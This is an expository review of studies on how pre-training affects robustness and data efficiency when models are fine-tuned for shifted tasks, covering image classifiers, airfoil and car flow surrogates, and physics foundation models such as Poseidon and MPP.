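In the wing example, the model's answer for iced wings came from pre-training, whether or not it was right. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem in deep networks. Models trained on ImageNet associate round yellow shapes with tennis balls, one of its classes. The researchers fine-tuned such a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes that don't include tennis balls, and pasted yellow circles onto the test images. The circles skewed the fine-tuned model's predictions but had little effect on a model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch. If yellow circles were common in actual use, pre-training would have made the model worse, a case of negative transfer.

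It follows from the theorem that training can correct the model's response to an unwanted feature if that feature varies in the task data without predicting the label. Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs, pre-trained a model on the altered dataset, and later added the square at random to the task images. Fine-tuning the whole model on these images removed its sensitivity to the square. Training only the last layer on frozen features did not remove it completely, presumably because the features still mixed the square with useful information.

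### How fine-tuning can damage useful features

Frozen features have an advantage under distribution shift. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that full fine-tuning can spoil predictions for new inputs even if pre-training found exactly the right features. Their result is for a two-layer linear network, in which the first layer computes features and the last layer turns them into a prediction.

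Suppose the true answer is x₁ + x₂. The network computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ and multiplies it by v, the weight of the last layer. Pre-training has correctly set b₁ and b₂ to 1, while v is new and starts at 0. Every task input is (1, 0), with answer 1.

If only the last layer is trained, v becomes 1 and the network is correct for every input. Full fine-tuning changes both v and b₁ until their product is 1. With very small steps, b₁² − v² keeps its initial value of 1, so training ends with v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. But b₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is always 0 in the task data, so the network predicts 0.79 instead of 1 for the new input (0, 1). Fine-tuning preserved the useful feature in the direction missing from the task data, but it fitted the last layer to a feature that had changed in the other direction.

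An easy precaution is to train the last layer first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, v is already 1 when full fine-tuning begins, so the error is zero and nothing changes. Kumar and colleagues prove that this works when the pre-trained features are perfect. For imperfect features they rely on experiments, which covered ten image shifts, such as from photographs to sketches and from North American satellite images to African and European ones. The average accuracies were:

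| Method | Unshifted images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were the two test sets designed to resemble the training data, as the theory predicts. Distortion may not be the whole explanation. In the linear theory, full fine-tuning leaves features unchanged in directions absent from the task data. But when Kumar and colleagues measured a real network on animal photographs, full fine-tuning had moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of unfamiliar ones.

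Training the last layer first helps preserve what the model learned in pre-training, but it doesn't remove bias from the task data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this method in their tint and class-frequency experiments, where it made models no more robust to the in-support shifts than ordinary fine-tuning did.

Training only the last layer, or training it first, is not always best for extrapolation. *RoFt-Mol* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of fine-tuning molecular models, testing them on molecules whose scaffolds (core structures) differed from those in the training set. For one pre-trained model, full fine-tuning averaged an AUC of 73.8 over eight classification tasks (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect), against 72.7 for training the last layer first and 71.5 for training only the last layer. Most of the gap between the first two comes from a single toxicity dataset,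 so I would not read much into the exact order.

But the last-layer methods lacked the advantage they had on images. One likely reason is that the pre-trained features are weaker, since Liu and colleagues note that molecular models are pre-trained on at most about 100 million molecules, while models in other fields are pre-trained on billions of samples.

### Later evidence for and against the rule

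The strongest apparent counterexample is *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which compared training from scratch with pre-training on ImageNet for many training methods. Pre-training raised accuracy under every type of shift, including spurious correlations (features that predict the label in training but not in use). For a standard network, average accuracy rose from 62% to 82% on five datasets with artificial shifts and from 54% to 62% on three with natural shifts.

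These are raw accuracies, however, and some of the training sets were tiny. One had just 65 images, and a pre-trained network would probably do better with so few even without a shift. Jeon and colleagues also left in 1% of counterexamples to each spurious correlation, from which a pre-trained model may learn more than one trained from scratch. They still found spurious correlation to be the hardest type of shift. Their result therefore doesn't refute the rule, but it limits the rule's practical importance, because a scientist with 65 measurements would want the extra 20 points of accuracy whether or not they count as robustness.

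A smaller exception is position bias, a classifier's reliance on where an object appears in an image. According to *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025), models pre-trained on ImageNet inherit some of this bias, but after fine-tuning they seem to have slightly less of it than models trained from scratch.

Results on tabular data fit the rule better. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* found that models pre-trained on real tables were the most accurate on both familiar and shifted data, but that their accuracy fell at least as much as that of other models when the data shifted. This is weak support for the rule because the study used only three datasets.

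Language models can also pick up biases from fine-tuning data despite very broad pre-training. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training examples with a spurious correlation. Models often, but not always, did worse when the share was 90% than when it was 10%. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), fine-tuning on financial advice from a right-leaning set of Reddit posts moved a model to the right on unrelated political topics. Adding a correction during fine-tuning more than halved this effect. These experiments show that pre-training does not prevent such biases, but they did not include models trained from scratch, so they cannot show whether it affects them.

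Zero-shot use avoids the problem because the model never trains on the biased task data, but it may not be accurate enough for specialised work. On the three natural datasets of Jeon and colleagues (wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides), zero-shot models averaged 32%, while standard pre-trained networks averaged 67% after fine-tuning.

### What the rule predicts for scientific models

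Pre-training should help most when the new inputs are missing from the task data but resemble inputs in the pre-training data, and when the relation between input and answer is the same in both datasets. An engineer who fine-tunes a model on one family of airfoils could reasonably expect better predictions for other families if the pre-training simulations included them. She should expect much less improvement at a Reynolds number that neither dataset covers. Such gaps may be common in science. Large image collections already contain many sketches and night-time photographs, but nobody may yet have simulated the extreme case that an engineer cares about.

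Pre-training should not help much when the task data are skewed. In the earlier example of flaps and angles, a fine-tuned network can confuse the two effects just as one trained from scratch can. A pre-trained tumour classifier may also learn to recognise the hospital that prepared a slide. Given the CelebA experiment, it may be worth spending part of the labelling budget on a small set of cases that breaks the correlation, such as simulations that vary flaps and angle independently.

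The rule also suggests that pre-training is unlikely to help with conditional shift. Fine-tuning on drag values from a coarse grid teaches the network to reproduce those values, even if its pre-training data came from a refined grid. Where the task data do not constrain the prediction, a pre-trained model may apply a relation that does not hold for the new system, so pre-training on an unrelated property could do harm.

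These predictions are less certain than the image results behind them. Those results come from classifiers, while most scientific models predict quantities such as forces or temperatures, whose errors can grow without limit outside the training range. To test the predictions directly, one could fine-tune a pre-trained model and train a control from scratch on the same simulations, then compare the two on new shapes and on data where a correlation between familiar inputs is reversed. If pre-training gave as much effective robustness to the reversed correlation as to the new shapes, that would be good evidence against the rule.

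## Air flow over wings: a change of shape against a change of physics

A partial differential equation describes how quantities such as pressure or temperature change from point to point. Its solution is a field, a value at every point in space. A surrogate for such an equation takes in a description of one problem, such as an object's shape and the conditions around it, and returns the field on a grid. Engineers then use the field to calculate the numbers they need, such as an airfoil's lift, which they get by adding up the pressure over its surface.

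The theory in the previous section concerned task data that differ from the cases the model is used on. Most studies of flow surrogates instead consider a new problem that differs from the pre-training data, and measure how many simulations of that problem an engineer needs.

### Changing the coefficients of an equation

Subramanian, Bhimji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Foundation Models for Scientific Machine Learning*, studied this question early on, with equations simple enough to control completely. One was Poisson's equation,

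−div(K∇u) = f

which describes, among other things, how heat settles in a solid. Here f gives the heat sources, K gives how readily heat flows in each direction, and u is the resulting temperature. The network received f and K on a 128 × 128 grid and returned u. It was a Fourier neural operator, a design that represents fields as sums of waves.

In the 32,768 pre-training examples, heat flowed between 1 and 5 times as readily in one direction as in the perpendicular direction. The new tasks used other ranges of this ratio. These were all covariate shifts, because K is an input and the equation stayed the same.

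| Ratio in the new task | Overlap with pre-training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.5 | Complete | Excellent zero-shot, and fine-tuning added nothing |
| 2.5 to 7.5 | Partial | Low zero-shot error, which fine-tuning reduced further |
| 5 to 10 | None, but adjacent | Good after fine-tuning |
| 10 to 20 | None | Poor zero-shot and with about ten examples, but still better than training from scratch |

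For ratios of 5 to 10, the fine-tuned network needed about 64 examples to reach an error of 1%, while the control trained from scratch needed about 8,000, more than 100 times as many. The benefit faded as the number of task examples approached the number used in pre-training. An equation that combined diffusion with a steady current gave a similar pattern.

A gain of 100 is probably too much to expect for air flow. The equations Subramanian and colleagues studied are linear, and their exact solution can be written in one line as a sum of waves, the same form a Fourier neural operator works with. Subramanian and colleagues say the study's main limitation is that it relies on this one design.

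### One pre-trained network and two new tasks

Air flow is harder, and an engineer's new problem may differ in its physics as well as its inputs. *UniFoil* (Kanchi, Somasekharan and colleagues, 2025) provides about 500,000 simulations of steady flow round two-dimensional airfoils, which researchers can use to study the two changes separately. They cover 30,000 conventional airfoils and 4,800 natural-laminar-flow airfoils, which are shaped to keep the thin layer of air next to the surface flowing smoothly along much of the airfoil.

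Most of the simulations use the Spalart–Allmaras turbulence model, which on its own treats that layer as turbulent almost from the front edge. Another set, which covers only laminar-flow airfoils, adds the eᴺ transition model to predict where the layer changes from smooth to turbulent.

Largely the same group used this collection to study transfer in *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026). They pre-trained one network on conventional airfoils and fine-tuned it on two tasks:

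| Data | Airfoils | Physics | Training simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Conventional | Spalart–Allmaras | 254,909 |
| Shape task | Laminar-flow | Spalart–Allmaras | 36,412 |
| Transition task | Laminar-flow | Spalart–Allmaras with eᴺ | 34,585 |

The network takes the coordinates of every grid point, the Mach number, the angle of attack and the Reynolds number. It returns two components of velocity, the local Mach number and the pressure. The inputs don't indicate whether a simulation included the transition model, so the same airfoil in the same conditions can have two different answers. The shape task is therefore a covariate shift, and the transition task adds a conditional shift to it.

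All three datasets cover the same conditions: Mach numbers from 0.10 to 0.85, angles from −2° to 6° and Reynolds numbers from 1 to 10 million. This rules out the kind of failure seen in the aircraft tests, where the surrogate was tested on angles missing from its training set.

The researchers also split the data by airfoil. Each airfoil appears in about 13 simulations, which all go into the same training, validation or test set. Every test shape is therefore new, which avoids the leakage that a random split would cause. The conditions match those in pre-training, so only the shape and physics differ.

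The changes of shape and physics are not perfectly separated. Nobody simulated the conventional airfoils with the transition model, so the change of physics can be measured only on top of the change of shape. The grid also grew from 292 to 304 points around the airfoil, though for both tasks.

### Failure without fine-tuning

On conventional airfoils held out of pre-training, the network's average error in the lift coefficient was 0.0266. Without fine-tuning, the error rose to 0.495 on the shape task and 0.330 on the transition task. Divided by the average magnitude of the lift coefficient in each task, these errors are 0.88 and 0.94. A model that always predicted zero lift would have a relative error of 1, so the pre-trained network was only slightly more accurate than that on both tasks.

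The failure came from a different family of shapes, and perhaps partly from the new grid. New shapes alone did not cause it, since the held-out conventional airfoils were also new. The error ratio is 19 for the shape task and 12 for the transition task, but the change of shape alone looks worse only because the airfoils in its test set produce more lift.

### How much data pre-training saved

Pochinapeddi and colleagues measured the gain by plotting error against the number of task simulations for both the fine-tuned network and its from-scratch control. On the shape task with 1,000 simulations, the fine-tuned network had an error of 0.0377 and the control 0.0529. The control's curve reaches 0.0377 at about 3,250 simulations, so the gain is 3.25.

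The researchers trained the control on 1,000 and 5,000 simulations but nothing in between, so they read the crossing from a straight line drawn between those two points on logarithmic scales. This gave a gain of 3.25. Fitting a smooth curve through all the points instead gives 2.8, and fitting a single power law gives 4.8. The shape task has the larger gain by all three methods, but the size of that gain is much less certain than an estimate with two decimal places would imply.

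The gain fell on both tasks as the amount of task data grew, and their order reversed:

| Task simulations | Gain on the shape task | Gain on the transition task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.25 | 2.58 |
| 5,000 | 1.56 | 1.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.37 | 1.70 |

The last figure is probably too low. It averages only two of three repeats, because in the third the control never matched the fine-tuned network, even with all the data. When both networks trained on the full datasets, pre-training made almost no difference to the shape task, with errors of 0.0262 for the fine-tuned network and 0.0266 for the control. On the transition task, the errors were 0.0287 and 0.0300. Each of these two comparisons is based on a single run.

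Pre-training saved more simulations at larger budgets, even though the gain fell. On the shape task it saved about 2,250 simulations at a budget of 1,000, about 2,800 at 5,000 and about 3,700 at 10,000, but these savings were a shrinking fraction of the total. On the transition task the savings grew faster, from about 1,600 to 4,300 and then 7,000 at the same budgets. Transition seems to be harder to learn, so the control needed more data to catch up. Whatever the reason, the penalty for a change of physics was not fixed.

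Pre-training could help despite the conditional shift because the fine-tuning data contained the new physics. The network could learn the new relation from that data while reusing what it had learned about flow in general.

Pre-training used 254,909 simulations. If it saves 2,250 per task, it would take about 113 new airfoil families to make up for them. Each engineer would also save only a modest amount of computing time. Kanchi and colleagues give an average of two minutes per simulation on one processor core, but their reported total of 134,400 core-hours implies nearer 16 minutes, so 2,250 simulations would take between 75 and 600 core-hours. Avoiding the same number of full aircraft simulations would save far more time.

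### What carried over

The pre-trained network might have helped only because it started with weights of a convenient size. To check this, Pochinapeddi and colleagues froze all its weights and trained a small add-on, called an adapter, that adjusted the frozen features. The adapter increased the number of parameters by 5%. They then attached the same adapter to a frozen network with random weights, which had never been pre-trained. The lift errors on the shape task with 1,000 simulations were:

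| Training method | Lift error |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0387 |
| Frozen pre-trained network with adapter | 0.0412 |
| From scratch | 0.0537 |
| Adjusting only the normalisation and output layers | 0.0566 |
| Frozen random network with adapter | 0.1117 |

The adapter on the pre-trained network gave 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over training from scratch. The adapter did far worse than training from scratch when the frozen weights were random, so the benefit came from features learned in pre-training, not from the adapter. Rescaling the pre-trained network's outputs wasn't enough, which suggests that the two families of airfoils differ in more than the size of their pressures and velocities.

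Full fine-tuning was the most accurate method on both tasks. The test airfoils came from the same family as the fine-tuning data, so this result agrees with the image experiments of Kumar and colleagues, where full fine-tuning was less accurate than last-layer training only when the test data were shifted.

### Many airfoils or many conditions

An engineer who can afford 1,000 simulations also has to decide which ones to run. She could simulate about 80 airfoils in 13 conditions each, as in the results so far, or about 850 airfoils in roughly one condition each. Pochinapeddi and colleagues tried both:

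| Task | Error, few airfoils | Error, many airfoils | Gain, few airfoils | Gain, many airfoils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.0377 | 0.0342 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Transition | 0.0457 | 0.0416 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Using many airfoils reduced the fine-tuned network's error by about 9% on both tasks. Matching that error with few airfoils would take about twice as many simulations, based on a rough interpolation between the errors at 1,000 and 10,000 simulations. Using many airfoils takes no extra work when software generates the grids automatically, as it did for UniFoil. It would be less attractive in a wind tunnel, where each new shape requires building a physical model.

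On the shape task, more airfoils also increased the gain from pre-training, and the ranges over three repeats did not overlap. The researchers attribute this to the network having already learned how flow varies with conditions, so that it could use the new data mainly to learn about shapes. On the transition task the ranges overlapped widely, perhaps because neither choice of data made up for the lack of transition in pre-training. This account is reasonable, but they did not test it separately.

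Simulating more conditions per airfoil still helped. With 10,000 simulations of 777 airfoils, the error was 15% lower on the shape task and 23% lower on the transition task than with 1,000 simulations of 851 airfoils. It makes sense to cover many shapes first and add conditions later.

### How far to trust the comparison

Each main result that uses less than the full training data is an average over three random selections of that data. At 1,000 simulations, the gain ranged from 3.16 to 3.38 on the shape task and from 2.35 to 2.81 on the transition task. The average difference was 0.68, but the 95% interval for the difference in a repeat of the study runs from 0.03 to 1.25, so the two gains could come out almost equal. There is no such interval for the reversal at 5,000 simulations, although the ranges there don't overlap either.

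The comparison with the control looks fair. The control trained for twice as many passes through the data because it learned more slowly, and its random start turned out to be the best of three compared later. However, the control and the fine-tuned network used the same learning rate, whereas Subramanian and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each amount of data.

A more serious limit is that all the transfer results come from one pre-trained network, a convolutional U-Net. Kanchi and colleagues chose it because it was the most accurate of five designs on the pre-training data, and the closest competitor took about 25 times as much computing to train. They report lift but not drag. Designers use laminar-flow airfoils mainly to reduce friction, which this network does not predict, so the change of physics may matter more for drag than these results indicate. They also have not checked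 the simulations against wind-tunnel measurements.

Results for cars show why one should not generalise from a single network. In *Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics*, Nerrise, Busch and colleagues (2026) pre-trained five surrogates on 500 simulations of one type of car, then fine-tuned them on four other collections that differed in body shape, simulation code, turbulence treatment and flow conditions. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in fewer than half of the comparisons. With only ten simulations of sport utility vehicles, where one would expect pre-training to help most, three of the five networks did better from scratch. The most accurate of them showed clear negative transfer, with an error in surface pressure of 0.067 from scratch and 0.081 after fine-tuning.

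One likely reason is that the pre-training set is smaller and narrower. Another is that the physics changed along with the shape. Nerrise and colleagues prove that the gap between a model's errors on old and new vehicles is at most the sum of two terms, one for the difference in shape and one for the difference in simulated physics. Choosing pre-training cars that look more like the new ones reduces only the shape term.

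Fine-tuning also made the surrogates less accurate on the original cars. Continuing to train on some of the old simulations, chosen for their similarity to the new vehicles, reduced this drop in accuracy in 77 of 80 settings, and accuracy on the new vehicles was about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Adapting without new simulations

An engineer may know which products she will need predictions for but not have simulated any of them. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2025) tested whether descriptions of the new cases are enough to adapt a surrogate. They built four datasets, covering hot rolling of metal slabs, sheet metal forming, electric motor rotors, and heatsinks for cooling electronics. They split each dataset along its most influential input, such as the thickness reduction in rolling, so that the training and test ranges did not overlap, and made easy, medium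 and hard versions of each split.

The surrogates trained on labelled simulations from the old range and unlabelled inputs from the new one. Training minimised

error on old simulations + λ · d(φ(old inputs), φ(new inputs))

where φ is the part of the network that turns the inputs into an internal representation, and d measures how different the representations of old and new inputs are. A larger λ puts more pressure on the network to make them look alike. In 1,508 training runs, Setinek and colleagues compared several network designs, four versions of d and several ways of choosing λ. The best result for each dataset on the medium shift was:

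| Task | New cases, without adaptation | New cases, with adaptation | Old range, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.262 | 0.199 | 0.020 |
| Sheet metal | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| Motor | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Heatsink | 0.490 | 0.365 | 0.315 |

Adaptation reduced the average error by about a quarter in each case, but in hot rolling the error was still ten times higher than in the old range. For sheet metal, the error in the quantity engineers use in practice, the stress along the centre line, rose from 0.032 to 0.132 even though the average error fell.

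These are also the best of many combinations, chosen using labels the engineer would not have. No method was consistently best, and a bad choice could be much worse than no adaptation. In hot rolling, one combination raised the error of the same network from 0.262 to 1.934.

Two of the methods for choosing λ estimate the error on new cases by giving more weight to old cases that resemble them. This assumes a pure covariate shift and requires the old data to cover the new inputs. In SIMSHIFT, the old and new input ranges don't overlap, so the exact weight of every old case would be zero. The methods must use approximate weights instead, which may be why they sometimes gave such poor values of λ.

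Some of the same researchers have since tried a more cautious approach. *Stabilizing Test-Time Adaptation of High-Dimensional Simulation Surrogates via D-Optimal Statistics* (Zimmel, Setinek and colleagues, 2026) adapts a trained surrogate using unlabelled new cases and eight stored examples from the original data. The stored examples help keep the network close to what it has learned. The method needs almost no computing, but it improved accuracy on shifted data by at most 7%.

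Even a few simulations of the new products would make adaptation safer. In hot rolling, the method that had an error of 1.934 had an error of 0.209 when Setinek and colleagues chose λ using labels from the new range. A few labels might not be enough to find the best setting, but they should be enough to rule out one that makes the error seven times worse.

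## Models pre-trained on many physical equations

A physics foundation model learns from simulations of several equations, whereas the surrogates for wings and cars learned from simulations of one kind of flow. The broader training is meant to let an engineer fine-tune the model on a new equation with little data. This could work because many equations combine the same few processes. For example, smoke drifts with the wind (advection) and spreads out (diffusion), and simpler equations describe each process alone.

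In *Multiple Physics Pretraining for Spatiotemporal Surrogate Models*, McCabe, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues (2023) tried this on advection and diffusion. They pre-trained a network on 100,000 simulations of each process, then fine-tuned it on simulations that combined the two. It reached a much lower error than a network trained from scratch, with far fewer simulations of the combined process. This is an unusually favourable case, since the new equation was the sum of two familiar ones.

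### How the models learn

A simulation of a changing system produces a series of frames, each giving the value of every field at every grid point. During pre-training, the model receives one or more frames and predicts a later one.

McCabe and colleagues pre-trained their full model, MPP, on fluid flows, shallow water and reacting chemicals. The fields in these systems have very different sizes, so MPP first rescales each example. It also has a learned vector for each type of field. At a point with velocity components u and v and pressure p, the shared part of the network receives

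u e_u + v e_v + p e_p

where e_u, e_v and e_p are the learned vectors. To add an unfamiliar field, a researcher only has to add a new vector. MPP doesn't receive the equation or its coefficients, so it has to infer them from the previous 16 frames.

Poseidon needs only one frame and the length of time to predict ahead. Herde, Raonić and colleagues (2024), in *POSEIDON*, pre-trained it on 77,840 simulations of two sets of flow equations, one for gases and one for incompressible fluids. Write S(t, a) for the state that develops from a starting state a after time t. Then, for any earlier time t₁,

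S(t₂, a) = S(t₂ − t₁, S(t₁, a))

Any frame in a simulation can serve as the starting point for every later frame. Each simulation has 11 frames, which form 66 pairs, including each frame paired with itself. Across all simulations, this gives about 5.1 million pre-training examples.

*DPOT* (2024) describes a model pre-trained on 12 datasets, with a little random noise added to the input frames to make long predictions more stable. *MORPH* (2025) introduces a model that accepts simulations in one, two or three dimensions. GPhyT (2025) is another model pre-trained on many physical equations.

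### What the developers report

Herde and colleagues fine-tuned Poseidon on 15 new tasks. Its largest version needed a median of about 20 simulations to match a Fourier neural operator trained from scratch on 1,024. The two networks have different designs, so a fairer control is scOT, the architecture underlying Poseidon, which Herde and colleagues also trained from scratch. Dividing Poseidon's reported gains over the Fourier neural operator by scOT's gives a median sample-efficiency gain of about 11-fold for Poseidon over scOT. Even this may overstate the benefit of pre-training, because the largest Poseidon has 629 million parameters, while scOT was closer in size to the smallest Poseidon, which has 21 million.

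The developers of DPOT and MPP report smaller improvements over from-scratch controls:

| Model | New task | Error from scratch | Error after fine-tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPOT | High-resolution turbulence | 0.167 | 0.135 | 19% |
| DPOT | Three-dimensional flow | 0.262 | 0.226 | 14% |
| DPOT | Steady-state problems | 0.0331 | 0.0230 | 31% |
| MPP | Three-dimensional flow, turbulent start | 0.098 | 0.094 | 4% |
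| MPP | Three-dimensional flow, random start | 0.299 | 0.264 | 12% |

The text of *DPOT* gives a more impressive figure for three-dimensional flow, a drop in error from 41% with a Fourier neural operator to 22.6% with its own pre-trained network. About four-fifths of that drop came from the change of network and the rest from pre-training.

McCabe and colleagues found a larger benefit when they left compressible flow out of pre-training and then fine-tuned on small amounts of it. They caution that nobody yet knows how far from the pre-training data such benefits persist, or even how to measure that distance.

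### Testing beyond the fine-tuning data

Herde and colleagues call all 15 of their tasks out-of-distribution because the tasks differ from the pre-training data. But after fine-tuning Poseidon on each task, they tested it on more simulations of the same task. An engineer may also need predictions for conditions missing from the fine-tuning data.

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for this, PhysBiasBench, in *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* It covers eight systems, including a spreading population (the Fisher–KPP equation), decaying turbulence and simple waves. Each model receives five frames and predicts the next ten.

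For each system, Chu and colleagues varied two things. One was the complexity of the starting state, such as the number of bumps in the initial wave. The other was the time step between frames, which they changed by keeping every frame of a simulation, every second frame, and so on up to every fifth. With five levels of each, there are 25 test conditions, of which only three appear in training:

| Starting state | Every frame | Every 2nd | Every 3rd | Every 4th | Every 5th |
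|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Both new | New start | New start | New start | Both new |
| Simple | New step | **Trained** | New pair | New pair | New step |
| Medium | New step | New pair | **Trained** | New pair | New step |
| Complex | New step | New pair | New pair | **Trained** | New step |
| Most complex | Both new | New start | New start | New start | Both new |

A "new pair" combines a starting complexity and a time step that each occur in training, but never together. In the outer rows and columns, the starting complexity, the time step, or both lie outside the training range.

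The labels are less accurate for Kolmogorov flow, in which a steady force stirs a fluid. Chu and colleagues changed the pattern of that force instead of the starting state, so the Kolmogorov rows represent a change in the equation.

### Time steps matter more than starting states

With training data spread evenly over the three trained conditions, the median error ratio was 1.9 for new time steps and 1.3 for new starting states. The mean for new time steps was much higher, at 4.8, partly because some models had tiny errors under familiar conditions. In absolute terms, the average relative error was 0.225 under the trained conditions, 0.287 for new starting states and 0.428 for new time steps. (A model that predicted zero everywhere would have an error of 1.)

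New pairs had an average error of 0.282, almost the same as for new starting states. So most of the extra error on new starting states may come from the unfamiliar combination, and little from going outside the range of complexity.

Waves were especially sensitive to the time step, with error ratios of around nine. The longest test step was only 25% longer than the longest training step, but small errors in speed accumulate over repeated predictions. At the longest test step, a wave travels 3.2 grid cells between frames, or 32 cells over ten predictions. If a network moved the wave only as far as it would travel at the longest training step, it would end up more than six cells behind. That is more than half the width of a typical bump in the starting state, so the prediction could have the right shape but a large error because the wave is in the wrong place. Chu and colleagues did not test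 this explanation, but it would account for the smaller effect in systems where the pattern barely moves.

The result matters even to an engineer who always uses the same time step, because a stiffer material could cause the same failure. Waves travel faster in a stiffer material, and a wave that travels 25% faster gives the network much the same input as one sampled at 25% longer intervals.

### Gains and losses from pre-training

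Chu and colleagues tested five designs (DPOT, GPhyT, MORPH, MPP and Poseidon) on the eight systems. For each of the 40 combinations, they compared a medium-sized pre-trained model with a network of the same design and size trained from scratch. Averaged over all 25 conditions, pre-training increased the error in 15 of the 40 combinations (37.5%). The mean change was a 2.3% increase in error.

That mean depends heavily on one combination, Poseidon on Fisher–KPP, where pre-training increased the error by 199%. Without that combination, the mean gain over the other 39 would be about 2.7%. Pre-training reduced Poseidon's error on decaying turbulence by 38%. Percentages also make losses look larger than gains, since an error can fall by at most 100% but rise by any amount. Pre-training helped more often than it hurt, but probably not reliably enough to assume that it will help on a new problem.

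On Fisher–KPP, pre-training made Poseidon less accurate only under unfamiliar conditions. Under the conditions used for fine-tuning, it slightly reduced the error, from 0.015 to 0.012 in the first predicted frame and from 0.019 to 0.016 in the fifteenth. Pre-training would therefore have appeared helpful in a test that used only data like the fine-tuning data.

The benefits also faded away from the fine-tuning data. On decaying turbulence, pre-training cut Poseidon's error under the trained conditions by nearly 80%, about twice the reduction over the whole grid. Whether a model benefited at all depended on its design. These are the errors on decaying turbulence under the trained conditions, in the fifteenth predicted frame:

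| Design | From scratch | Pre-trained, same size |
|---|---|---|
| DPOT | 0.81 | 0.18 |
| Poseidon | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| GPhyT | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| MORPH | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| MPP | 1.05 | 1.00 |

Pre-training turned three almost useless models into fairly good ones but did little for the other two. MORPH and MPP were both pre-trained on data that included incompressible flow, which obeys the same equations as the decaying turbulence, so the absence of those equations from pre-training can't explain their results.

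MPP showed negative transfer most often, on six of the eight systems. One possible reason is that its developers pre-trained it on 16 frames at a time, while Chu and colleagues gave it five.

### Larger models and different training data

Larger pre-trained models were usually more accurate, but not by much. The largest version was the most accurate in 23 of the 40 combinations, and it reduced error by a median of about 7.5% relative to the smallest version. In a quarter of comparisons, a medium or large model did worse than the small one. On waves, the large version of MORPH had about a third less error than the small version, while the medium version had 50% more.

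Larger models also had higher error ratios. For conditions with a new time step, the mean ratio was 3.2 for models trained from scratch, 4.2 for small pre-trained models and 6.3 for large ones. The ratios rose mainly because the larger models' errors fell more under the training conditions than under new ones.

Chu and colleagues also changed the balance of the training data while keeping the total amount fixed. One mixture contained mostly simple starting states with short time steps, and another mostly complex starting states with long ones. Averaged over all models and systems, the results were:

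| Test conditions | Error, mostly simple | Error, mostly complex | Ratio, mostly simple | Ratio, mostly complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.240 | 0.224 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| New pair | 0.298 | 0.283 | 2.46 | 2.77 |
| New start | 0.304 | 0.288 | 2.40 | 2.66 |
| New step | 0.436 | 0.424 | 4.33 | 4.98 |
| Both new | 0.429 | 0.416 | 4.36 | 4.96 |

The complex mixture gave a lower average error in every row, even though the ratios went up. Compared with the balanced mixture, it reduced the error by up to 9.5% in conditions with long time steps but increased it by up to 8% in some conditions with short ones.

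These small effects are not surprising, because all three mixtures contained the same three conditions in different proportions. None added a new time step, so the experiment shows little about the effect of broader training data. An engineer could add new time steps to the training data with almost no extra work, by keeping different frames from existing simulations. Broadening the range of starting states would require new simulations, but it seems less urgent in this benchmark.

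### Shocks and fractures

Most of the systems in PhysBiasBench change smoothly from point to point. Explosions and cracks produce sudden jumps, which are rare in the data used to pre-train these models. *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (Rautela, Most and colleagues, 2026) tested small versions of Poseidon and MORPH on two such problems. Several of the researchers had helped develop MORPH.

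In the first problem, an explosive drives a shock wave through layers of metal and plastic. In the second, cracks spread and join in a sheet of tungsten. The models received only the first frame of a simulation and had to predict the last. When fine-tuned on all the training data, MORPH had a mean squared error of 0.054 on the shock problem, compared with 0.139 for Poseidon. Poseidon did slightly better on the fracture problem, with an error of 0.037 compared with 0.041 for MORPH.

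Rautela and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with training from scratch at different amounts of data:

| Problem | Simulations | Poseidon | MORPH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 100 to 1,600 | Pre-training clearly helped with little data | Pre-training helped slightly, and the difference vanished with more data |
| Fracture | 4,000 to 64,000 | Pre-training helped throughout, most with little data | Pre-training hurt throughout |

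At best, pre-training halved the squared error, so the typical size of a mistake fell by about 30%. On the shock problem, MORPH trained from scratch beat the fine-tuned Poseidon at every amount of data, so the choice of network mattered more than pre-training.

Poseidon was at a disadvantage on the shock problem, though. It accepts only 128 × 128 grids with four fields, so Rautela and colleagues shrank the 1,120 × 400 images and copied the single density field four times, while MORPH could use the full resolution. Shrinking the images that much may well erase a thin boundary between two metals.

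The fracture images were already the right size for Poseidon, which makes that comparison cleaner. Poseidon may also have transferred better because its pre-training included long jumps in time, like the jump from the first frame to the last. The learning rate may have mattered too, since it was ten times higher on fracture than on the shock problem. Large training steps can erase useful features learned in pre-training, but Rautela and colleagues do not report whether a lower rate would have improved the pre-trained MORPH's results.

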